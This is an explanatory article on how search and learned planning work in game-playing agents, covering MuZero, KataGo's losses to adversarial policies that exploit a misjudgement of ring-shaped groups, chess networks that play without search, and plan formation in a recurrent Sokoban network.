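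With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior and enough simulations, search scored higher than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was much smaller than with the true model. In Breakout, it never scored higher than the policy alone. Complete MuZero agents did score higher in Breakout with search than without it, so that benefit may come largely from the evaluator, which this experiment left out.

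### Why search can work in an inaccurate model

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero on five games, along with a decoder that turns its hidden states back into pictures. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards stayed recognisable for several moves ahead, while the Atari pictures soon lost small moving objects such as the ball. In Go, the value estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors partly cancelled when the search averaged them. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman declined once the search reached thousands of simulations.

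He and colleagues propose that the prior helps too, by keeping the search where the model is accurate. The prior has learned to match the agent's behaviour, and the model is most accurate for actions the agent often takes, so a search that follows the prior should encounter fewer model errors. A prior also helps by pointing to good actions, but that benefit should be about the same in the true model and the learned one. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior did more harm in the learned model than in the true one, and extra simulations did not quickly undo it. In Cart Pole, the researchers also found smaller errors along the simulated paths with the learned prior than with the uniform one.

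Breakout doesn't fit this pattern. The learned model was also more accurate for likelier actions there, but removing the prior hurt search no more with the learned model than with the true one. Perhaps unguided search fails in Breakout whichever model it uses. In an example from *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026), one of ten actions leads forward at each step and the other nine lead to a dead end. A thousand random sequences have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one when it is three steps long, but only one chance in ten million when it is ten steps long, even with a perfect model. If that explains Breakout, the result doesn't refute the proposal, but the support for it still comes from two small control tasks.

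The prior may also protect the search from errors in the evaluator, as the breadth-first experiment suggests. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem in robot control. They took MR.Q, which learns a model but acts from its fast policy, and added the planner from TD-MPC2. The two systems' models were about equally accurate, yet on one standard set of tasks the planner cut MR.Q's average score from 1.46 to 0.67. The evaluator had learned to judge the fast policy's actions, and it overestimated the results of the planner's actions. A modified system that trained ten evaluators and used the lowest estimate scored 1.54, and going back to two evaluators lowered the score by 0.63. The mismatch should be smaller in MuZero, whose evaluator learns from games that the search itself played.

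### Which preferences the search can express

If someone reversed the scoring of Go after training, AlphaZero's search would adjust, at least near the end of the game. MuZero's search would not, however long it ran, because it relies on the network's predictions even for finished positions. MuZero would keep playing to win under the old scoring until it had learned from games under the new scoring.

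As in AlphaZero, the parts all learn from the same rewards, so they should mostly rank outcomes alike. If the evaluator did give a high value to an outcome that the policy never leads to, search could act on that preference only if the prior let it try the first steps, the model correctly predicted where they led, and the evaluator scored the predicted outcome highly. The model is least reliable for actions the policy rarely takes, so search can express a preference that the policy lacks only in futures the model predicts well, which are mostly close to what the policy already does. In other futures, an apparent preference may be a prediction error.

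van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, put MuZero through a test close to a revaluation test. An agent can finish at either of two places, the first worth 4 and the second worth 2. After training, the first place drops to 1, and the agent practises only in a small area around it that it cannot leave. It therefore experiences the new reward but not the routes that lead there from elsewhere. An agent that planned well would now head for the second place from almost anywhere outside that area. MuZero did not adapt effectively, even though the task was a simple one about driving a car up a hill.

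Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found that two other systems with learned models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly. They attribute MuZero's failure partly to its evaluator, which learns only from states that the agent visits and so keeps its old estimates everywhere else. To illustrate this, they compared two simple planners on a small grid. One used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states, and the other updated only the value of the state it was in. Both learned the original task equally well, but after the reward changed, only the planner that updated random states learned to head for the second place.

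## KataGo: errors that more search does not remove

Some of MuZero's mistakes come from its learned model, but KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, searches with the exact rules of Go. It learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does, and with a few hundred simulations per move it is stronger than any human player. Yet even with ten million simulations per move, it loses most of its games to an opponent that a novice can beat.

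### An opponent trained against one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such opponents, which they call adversaries. An adversary learns by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. Its tree search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started with early versions of KataGo playing without search, then moved to stronger versions and larger search budgets as the adversary improved.

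The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search. It steered the game into positions where KataGo passed too early, then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead. Just before these passes, the evaluator put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5 per cent, but KataGo won only 1.2 per cent of the games. With a search of eight simulations per move, KataGo lost only 15 per cent of the time, and with 32 the adversary could no longer exploit it. The end of the game was only two passes away, so a short search could reach it and use the actual result.

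The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a second adversary with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary relies on captures. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The adversary places a few stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of connected stones, which the adversary gradually surrounds from outside and captures. KataGo's evaluator typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

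The adversary is weak against anyone else. It lost to a novice on the research team and earned a novice's ranking over 2,300 games on a public server. But the weakness it exploits extends beyond one program and one sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server.

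### What KataGo misjudges

In 2023, Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion under the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree. If the group forms a ring, the totals can keep going round, so the network may count the same liberties two or three times and treat a group in danger as safe.

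Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this was roughly right. When he edited misjudged positions to break the ring, the error disappeared, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues found the same when they broke the ring in one position by changing the colour of a single stone. This altered the score by at most a point and left the best moves the same, but it greatly changed the network's evaluation.

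Wu estimates that large rings in danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a counting method that fails only on rings has very little effect on the network's performance in training. Self-play may also hide the error, because an opponent that makes the same mistake will seldom exploit it.

### How much search helps

KataGo without search lost all 1,000 of its games against the second adversary. It lost 97 per cent of games with 4,096 simulations per move, 82 per cent with a million, and 72 per cent with ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so either could be off by ten points or more, but the loss rate clearly fell from 97 per cent. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 simulations per move in all these games.

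A longer search might lower KataGo's loss rate simply by leading it to form fewer rings, without improving its judgement. To test its judgement directly, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 simulations per move, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each, a Go expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and the researchers had KataGo search it again with more simulations. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 simulations, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. Search therefore corrected many of the errors, at simulation counts that are practical for some uses.

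They then repeated the exercise with five games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, and gave it a billion simulations for each decisive position. It chose a losing move in all five.

### Errors that the prior and evaluator share

A tree search can correct its network's errors only if some simulations reach the end of the game or a position that the evaluator scores correctly. If only the prior or only the evaluator is wrong, the other may make up for it. More search may not help when both are wrong in the same way. KataGo's evaluator scores the position as won while the ring is in danger, and if its prior also gives too little probability to the moves that would capture the ring, most simulations will follow lines in which the ring survives.

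The prior and evaluator are likely to share errors because, as in AlphaZero, they come from one network and the prior learns from searches that relied on the evaluator. Wu found that in three other programs of the same type, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, both the prior and the evaluator badly misjudged ring positions.

The amount of search needed to find such an error can grow very quickly with the length of the trap. Suppose each correct attacking move gets only 1 per cent of the simulations that reach the position before it, and the defender's replies don't reduce that share further. About one simulation in 10,000 will then reach a capture that takes two attacking moves, compared with one in 100 million for four moves and one in ten billion for five.

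The adversary's games fit this account. In a sample of games that the earlier adversary won against KataGo running 1,600 simulations, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. When the fully trained adversary beat KataGo running ten million simulations, the average was 8.4 moves. That adversary had trained against much larger search budgets, and Wang and colleagues think it had learned to favour traps that take more moves to complete.

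### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Wu had already added the first to KataGo in December 2022, by starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version using just 32 simulations per move. But adversaries given further training could beat the improved versions of KataGo, still mostly by capturing rings.

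One new adversary used a different method, the "gift attack". KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The adversary won 91 per cent of its games against KataGo at 512 simulations per move, but did much worse when KataGo used more simulations. In the discussion under the forum post *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that the prior and evaluator share this error too, but search corrects it more easily than the ring error because it is only two or three moves deep.

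For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a copy of KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved copy. After nine rounds, the program beat all the adversaries it had trained against. The next adversary, trained against this version, still won 42 per cent of games when the program used 65,536 simulations per move. Training that adversary took about a quarter as much computation as training the defended program.

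For the third defence, the researchers tested whether convolution caused the weakness by training a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network whose layers can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of a top professional with 32,768 simulations per move. The original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 simulations per move, but after further training won 78 per cent at 65,536. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness, though it may help explain KataGo's particular method of counting.

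The table shows how some of the new adversaries fared as the defended programs searched more. The adversaries always used 600 simulations per move.

| Defended program | Adversary's method | Adversary's wins, smaller budget | Adversary's wins, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a nearly fixed interior | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large oblong ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
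| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring with many stones open to capture | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, after passing in the opening | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

Search defended well against some adversaries and poorly against others. Tseng and colleagues compared these results with how quickly extra search helps a program beat a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies, so a given increase in search helped less against these attacks than in ordinary play.

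Much of the attack is in the adversaries' fast policies, and they can win with less search than the programs they attack. The researchers kept the defended programs at 512 simulations per move and reduced the budgets of the gift adversary and the two in the last rows of the table. These adversaries still won between 55 and 91 per cent of their games with 64 simulations, and between 13 and 29 per cent with no search. In the earlier study, raising the adversary's budget above 600 didn't help it.

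Since convolution was not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suggested self-play as a likely remaining one. A later experiment by Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), reported in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, makes that less certain. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, then had both play the original adversary from positions that already contained rings. The purely convolutional network lost 70 per cent of these games, so learning from human games had not prevented the error. Large rings are rare in human games too, which fits Wu's view that the networks are trained on too few of them.

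The other network mixed convolutional and transformer layers and lost only 24 per cent of its games. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. The fully transformer-based program had also done well against the original adversary before Tseng and colleagues trained a new one specifically to beat it.

### A wrong estimate or a different aim

KataGo loses to these adversaries because it misjudges who is winning. When it ignores the danger to a ring of its stones, its evaluator predicts a win, and the predicted chance of winning drops sharply only when the capture is close. KataGo is still trying to win, and none of these studies found a program pursuing any other goal.

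KataGo's losing moves alone don't show that it is making a mistake. A program that judged every position correctly but preferred to lose whenever a large ring appeared could play the same moves in the five positions that Wang and colleagues searched with a billion simulations. KataGo's mistake persisted through that search, as a preference would, even though more search might be expected to correct a mistake.

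A program can also avoid the trap without understanding it. As the second adversary's training went on, its win rate against an early version of KataGo fell. Wang and colleagues think this version played more defensive moves when far ahead, and some of those moves happened to save its stones. They compare such cases to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at recognising it.

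Changing the circumstances can help distinguish a mistake from a preference. Wang and colleagues also tested six positions in which the capture was only three moves away. KataGo found a winning move in five of them with 500,000 simulations, and in the sixth with 2.5 million. The imaginary program would still have chosen to lose. Its evaluator would also have predicted the loss, while KataGo's predicted a win. Many systems have no evaluator that predicts the result, so this second check is not possible for them, and an observer may mistake a persistent error for a preference.

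## Leela Chess Zero and other chess networks that play without search

The Go program KataGo sometimes loses because its prior and evaluator share an error that its search cannot correct. Some chess networks, by contrast, play without tree search, so their strength shows how much of the work of search a trained network can do itself. Researchers who examined the internals of one of them, Leela Chess Zero's policy network, found signs of look-ahead. They also found a preference for safe moves, which sometimes overrides a winning move the network has already worked out.

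### Imitating Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, a chess engine that relies on extensive search. For every position in 10 million human games from the website Lichess, they had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,900 days.

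Their largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths), takes a position and a move and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the move's value. The program runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the one with the highest prediction. Comparing moves this way is technically a very small search, but the program never generates the opponent's replies, so any information about later play must come from the network.

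The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for the Stockfish setting it had learned from. Only 1.3 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. In a tournament between programs, it earned an Elo rating of 2299, about 400 points below the same Stockfish setting. Larger networks were stronger, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the larger network's size added only 40.

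The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. Each played in three ways: by choosing its policy's top move, by comparing its evaluator's scores one move ahead, and by running a full tree search. The table gives Elo ratings, with the share of puzzles solved in brackets.

| Program | Policy alone | Evaluator, one move ahead | 400 simulations |
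|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

Leela's policy used only one network pass per move and was about as strong as the 270-million-parameter network. In both programs, the evaluator played better than the policy, and tree search added more than 400 rating points over the evaluator.

### Grandmaster strength

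On Lichess, the network of Ruoss and colleagues earned a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against humans, which the paper describes as grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it earned only 2299. An Elo rating only describes results within a particular group of opponents, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If they were on one scale, the higher-rated player would score about 97 per cent against the lower-rated one. The network was also rated 2299 in a tournament, but this does not independently confirm the lower Lichess figure, because the researchers set the tournament's scale to match it.

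Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on. Most humans on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do.

Resignations matter because the network is bad at finishing games. Its training data scores every forced checkmate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so it does not learn to prefer mate in three to mate in five. It also has no memory of its earlier plan, so it can switch between winning lines until it makes a mistake. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network scored all five above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirmed those scores. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect a small amount of search.

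Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call such networks master strength. They point out that the evidence from games against humans comes almost entirely from online blitz, where ratings are well above those for in-person games, and that nobody has evaluated any of these networks at the slow time controls of classical chess. The rating of 2895 shows that the network can beat strong humans at fast online chess, but a grandmaster would have much more time to search in a classical game.

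### Look-ahead within a single pass

A network that plays in one pass may still do some look-ahead inside its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network, a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each square of the board. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network failed, so that simple pattern recognition was less likely to be enough. Each puzzle has a known best line that starts with Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move, which the researchers call the third move.

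Researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that Leela preferred a different move. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into a run on the original. If this made Leela less likely to choose the correct first move, Leela had been relying on information stored at that square. Copying the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect, on average enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination, the next most influential square had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50 to 37 per cent.

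Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions, which here are squares. The researchers blocked only this connection, one of about 1.5 million between squares in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect on the probability the network gave the correct move was at least as large as a cut from 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe of a network with random weights.

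These results show look-ahead along one line of play in positions the researchers chose for their difficulty. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) studied that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reports that disturbing the squares involved in one good line often made Leela choose an alternative. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe could read the seventh only poorly. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The attention head identified by Jenner and colleagues mattered most when the opponent captured the piece Leela had just moved, and in some other types of puzzle no single head had a strong effect.

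A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of planning, but a recurrent network can plan for longer by reusing its layers.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They approximated its layers with simpler units, many of which correspond to recognisable chess ideas, such as a square from which the opponent's queen threatens checkmate. They suppressed units and measured the effects to trace a pathway of influence for each candidate move. The pathways ran largely in parallel, and the information in each gradually became concentrated on the squares where the move begins and ends.

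Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White can checkmate immediately with the queen. BT4 gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture that does not end the game. The researchers traced the error to units that gave too much weight to White's defensive needs. This is only one position, but a much larger study of the network that Jenner and colleagues used found a similar bias.

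### Winning moves that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's policy network would play if it stopped at each layer. They removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the intermediate activations to the network's output stage, a technique known as the logit lens. Play improved with depth, from a rating of 1082 after 11 of the 15 layers to 1670 after 14 layers and 2268 for the full network.

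The improvement was not steady for every position. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. The network failed about 1,140 of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the paper's figures imply that about 450 of those failures were forgotten puzzles. Forgetting also occurred in other Leela networks.

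Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 difficult forgotten puzzles for closer study. They kept only puzzles in which the network, given the correct first move, would probably play the rest of the winning line. About 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and almost half led to checkmate, often in two moves. Most solutions began with a check or a capture, but in 68 per cent of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead.

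The network still looked ahead in these positions. The researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues and found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. In one forgotten mate in two, the network gave the correct move a final probability of 5.8 per cent, which fell to 1.0 per cent when the researchers blocked the connection from the third move's destination square to the first's. Look-ahead still supported the correct move, but other computations outweighed it. In 63 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer's final processing step.

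To find out what the late layers favoured, the researchers used the scoring terms of an older version of Stockfish, which measure properties such as the safety of each king. For each layer they calculated

preference for a property = Σ π(m) × (value after move m − value before it)

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Suppose a layer gives 0.9 to a quiet move that raises the safety of its own king by 10 points and 0.1 to a sacrifice that lowers it by 40. Its preference for king safety is then 9 − 4 = 5. Across 10,000 ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the later layers increasingly favoured protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

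This pattern alone could be a coincidence, so Sandmann and colleagues tested it by steering the network. They calculated which change in the activations would make the final policy give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and added the opposite change one layer before the end. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the large collection. They had used none of these puzzles to choose the direction or strength of the steering. On the general set, the network's success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. Random changes of the same kind helped far less.

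On the general set, the steered network gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. Nearly half the gains were puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than undo the override. It might have worked simply by favouring checks and captures, which begin most solutions. Among the 31 properties the researchers compared, those more closely tied to such moves did tend to steer better. But three of the four safety properties steered better than this link predicted, with the opponent's threats exceeding the prediction by the most. A leaning towards safety is therefore the best available explanation, although the researchers have not shown how the network implements it and steered only one network.

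### The disagreement with search

Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns to reproduce the visit shares of a tree search. To check whether the policy was copying a search that avoided sacrifices, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the winning move, which had the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. The network would therefore have learned to play the winning move if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and the network seems to have carried over a tendency to avoid sacrifices from more common positions, where it works well.

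The researchers also ran the full engine's search with two priors, one from the final layer and one from the layer before it. The table shows how often the engine played the winning move. With a budget of one position, the engine plays the prior's top move.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, final layer | Forgotten puzzles, layer before | Puzzles the final layer solves, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
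| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

Search almost always corrects the override, but the final layer's bias towards safer moves means that the correction takes more computation. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's evaluator gave better winning chances to the position after the correct move than to the one after the policy's choice, so once the search tries the winning move, the evaluation usually favours returning to it. KataGo's search could not correct the policy's errors on rings in this way because its evaluator was wrong too.

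When Leela chooses a move in one pass, a ranking that puts winning first but also penalises danger predicts its choice in these positions better than one that considers only winning. When Leela searches 2,048 positions, the ranking no longer needs the danger penalty to predict its choice. This is good evidence that a fast policy can have a preference of its own, since neither its training target nor the evaluator's comparison supports the safer move.

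The preference may still reflect a misjudged chance of winning, since the final layer might treat sacrifices as risky because they usually fail. Steering can't settle this, because the network might respond in the same way whether the change reduced the weight it gives to danger or its estimate of the danger. The evaluator can't settle it either. Before the first move, it gives Leela a 21.6 per cent chance of winning, compared with 75.6 per cent after the correct move. The estimate could be low because the network does not detect the win. It could also be low because the evaluator learned to predict the results of games, and Leela is likely to play a different move. Averaging the evaluator's estimates over the moves the policy was likely to play gave 23.0 per cent, close to the original 21.6.

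### Training for play without search

Miłosz and colleagues argue that training a network to imitate a search prepares it poorly to play without one. The share of visits a search gives each move is a good guide to which moves deserve attention, but a network that always plays its top move can't recover, as a search can, when the best move is ranked second. The training games also come from a program that searches, so they contain different positions from those a weaker, searchless player would reach.

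They therefore took BT4 and gave it 2,000 further training steps on games it played against itself without search. After each move, the training made that move more or less likely according to

(1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

where v is the evaluator's expected score, from 0 to 1, for the player to move in a position. The position after the move, s′, belongs to the opponent, so the formula subtracts its score from 1. If a player expects 0.5 before a move and the opponent expects 0.2 after it, the result is 0.3 and the move becomes more likely.

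Training of this kind can make a network play one line and stop trying others. Without a safeguard, the network came to put 99.9 per cent of its probability at the start of the game on a single sequence of four moves. The main method adds a penalty for abandoning moves that the original BT4 rated highly. The penalty is the same divergence that keeps AlphaZero's visit shares close to its prior.

Accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77 to 81 per cent on checkmates in four moves. Playing strength rose by about 12 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. Some of this gain in strength may be luck, because it is small and the researchers had tried many settings.

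In 71 per cent of the puzzle positions where the original network chose wrongly, it ranked the winning move second. Further training corrected 29 per cent of these, but only 11 per cent of the positions where the winning move was third, and none where it was sixth or lower. It also corrected none where the original network gave the winning move a probability below 5 per cent. This kind of training can only reinforce moves that the network sometimes tries, so the fast policy's existing preferences limited what it could learn.

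Miłosz and colleagues suggest that their training permanently restores winning moves that the last layers had pushed down, as steering did temporarily. Many winning moves ranked second, which fits this idea, but a move can rank second for other reasons. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a different network from the one that Sandmann and colleagues steered.

### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

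A network can improve at puzzles without becoming a stronger player. In one alternative, Miłosz and colleagues replaced their penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over all legal moves. The resulting network also reached 94.9 per cent on the puzzles, but its rating was 6 points below the original's, which is within the margin of error.

Training BT4 directly on puzzle solutions made the contrast much greater. Its accuracy on unseen puzzles rose to 96.8 per cent, the highest in the study, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, the retrained network won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

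The researchers attribute the loss to training on positions that do not arise in the network's own play. Every puzzle has a winning move, often a sacrifice, whereas most positions in a game do not. A network trained only on puzzles may learn to play for a winning attack where none exists.

For the same reason, the gains from steering don't show that Leela would win more games if it played more boldly. Most of the overriding happens in the last layer, but that layer also raised the rating of the network's moves by about 600 points, so some of the caution that makes Leela fail puzzles may help it in ordinary play.

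## A Sokoban network that learned to plan inside its own layers

Leela Chess Zero's policy network has to look ahead in a single pass, but a recurrent network runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its internal state between runs. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play the puzzle game Sokoban. It behaved as if it planned, although they hadn't given it a model of the game or a search procedure. Other researchers have since read the network's plans from its activations, changed those plans, and traced much of the circuit that builds them.

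### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A badly placed box can also block the others, and one wrong early push may make a level unsolvable. The levels in most of these studies have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight playing area. The agent gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 1 for taking a box off and a small amount for every step. An agent that takes the first available point may miss the 10 points for finishing.

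Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The standard version has three layers. Each layer keeps a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square, and updates each square mainly from its immediate neighbours. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a tick. The memory then carries over to the next move. The network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of future reward, which is used only in training. Training was model-free, meaning it simply made actions more likely when they led to more reward than the network had estimated.

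After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels from the standard set. A deep network without memory solved 96 per cent, and a network designed to simulate future play solved 84 per cent. On the hardest levels, a larger DRC solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes. A tree search that used a small DRC as its policy prior solved 94 per cent but took ten hours.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from little data and benefit from extra thinking time. To test the effect of extra thinking time, they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels while the network kept running. The DRC's success rate rose by about 5 per cent, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

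### Reading and changing the plans

Good rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour without any planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a DRC to find out whether it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They guessed that the network would plan square by square, and trained probes for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either value can also be "never". Each probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, so it has little capacity to compute the answer itself. These probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly. Across the whole board, their predictions usually formed connected routes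 from boxes to targets, though sometimes with a step missing.

The routes form gradually. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plans decoded with the probes increasingly matched the agent's later behaviour. In some levels, a direct but impossible route for a box appeared first, and a longer, workable one then replaced it.

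To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then steered the network by adding the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when steered with random vectors of similar size.

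| Layer steered | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These were simple, handmade levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, because the network often resisted pushes that would have ruined the level. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent with all three alternatives. This probably worked better in the handmade levels because the agent was choosing a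 path there before it reached any box, whereas its steps usually follow from its plan for a box.

Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The network solved more additional levels with five extra steps to think at stages of training when the probes could read its plans better. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if thinking time helps by improving the plan.

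The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several routes growing at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel two-way search, which is efficient because each half covers only part of the distance. Their evidence was a collection of examples. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, later gave the trained network and the same research question to a team of AI agents that had no internet access. On average the team rediscovered 76 per cent of the study's findings, but it missed the two-way planning.

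### How the circuit builds and abandons a plan

Stronger evidence for two-way planning came from the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a different channel, which covers the whole board. In one channel, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold routes of this kind for boxes, the agent or both, and the researchers call these path channels.

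Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and the second push then transfers to a short-term channel.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the network's solve rate fell by 58 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing just 37 of them, chosen at random, still lowered the solve rate by 41 per cent.

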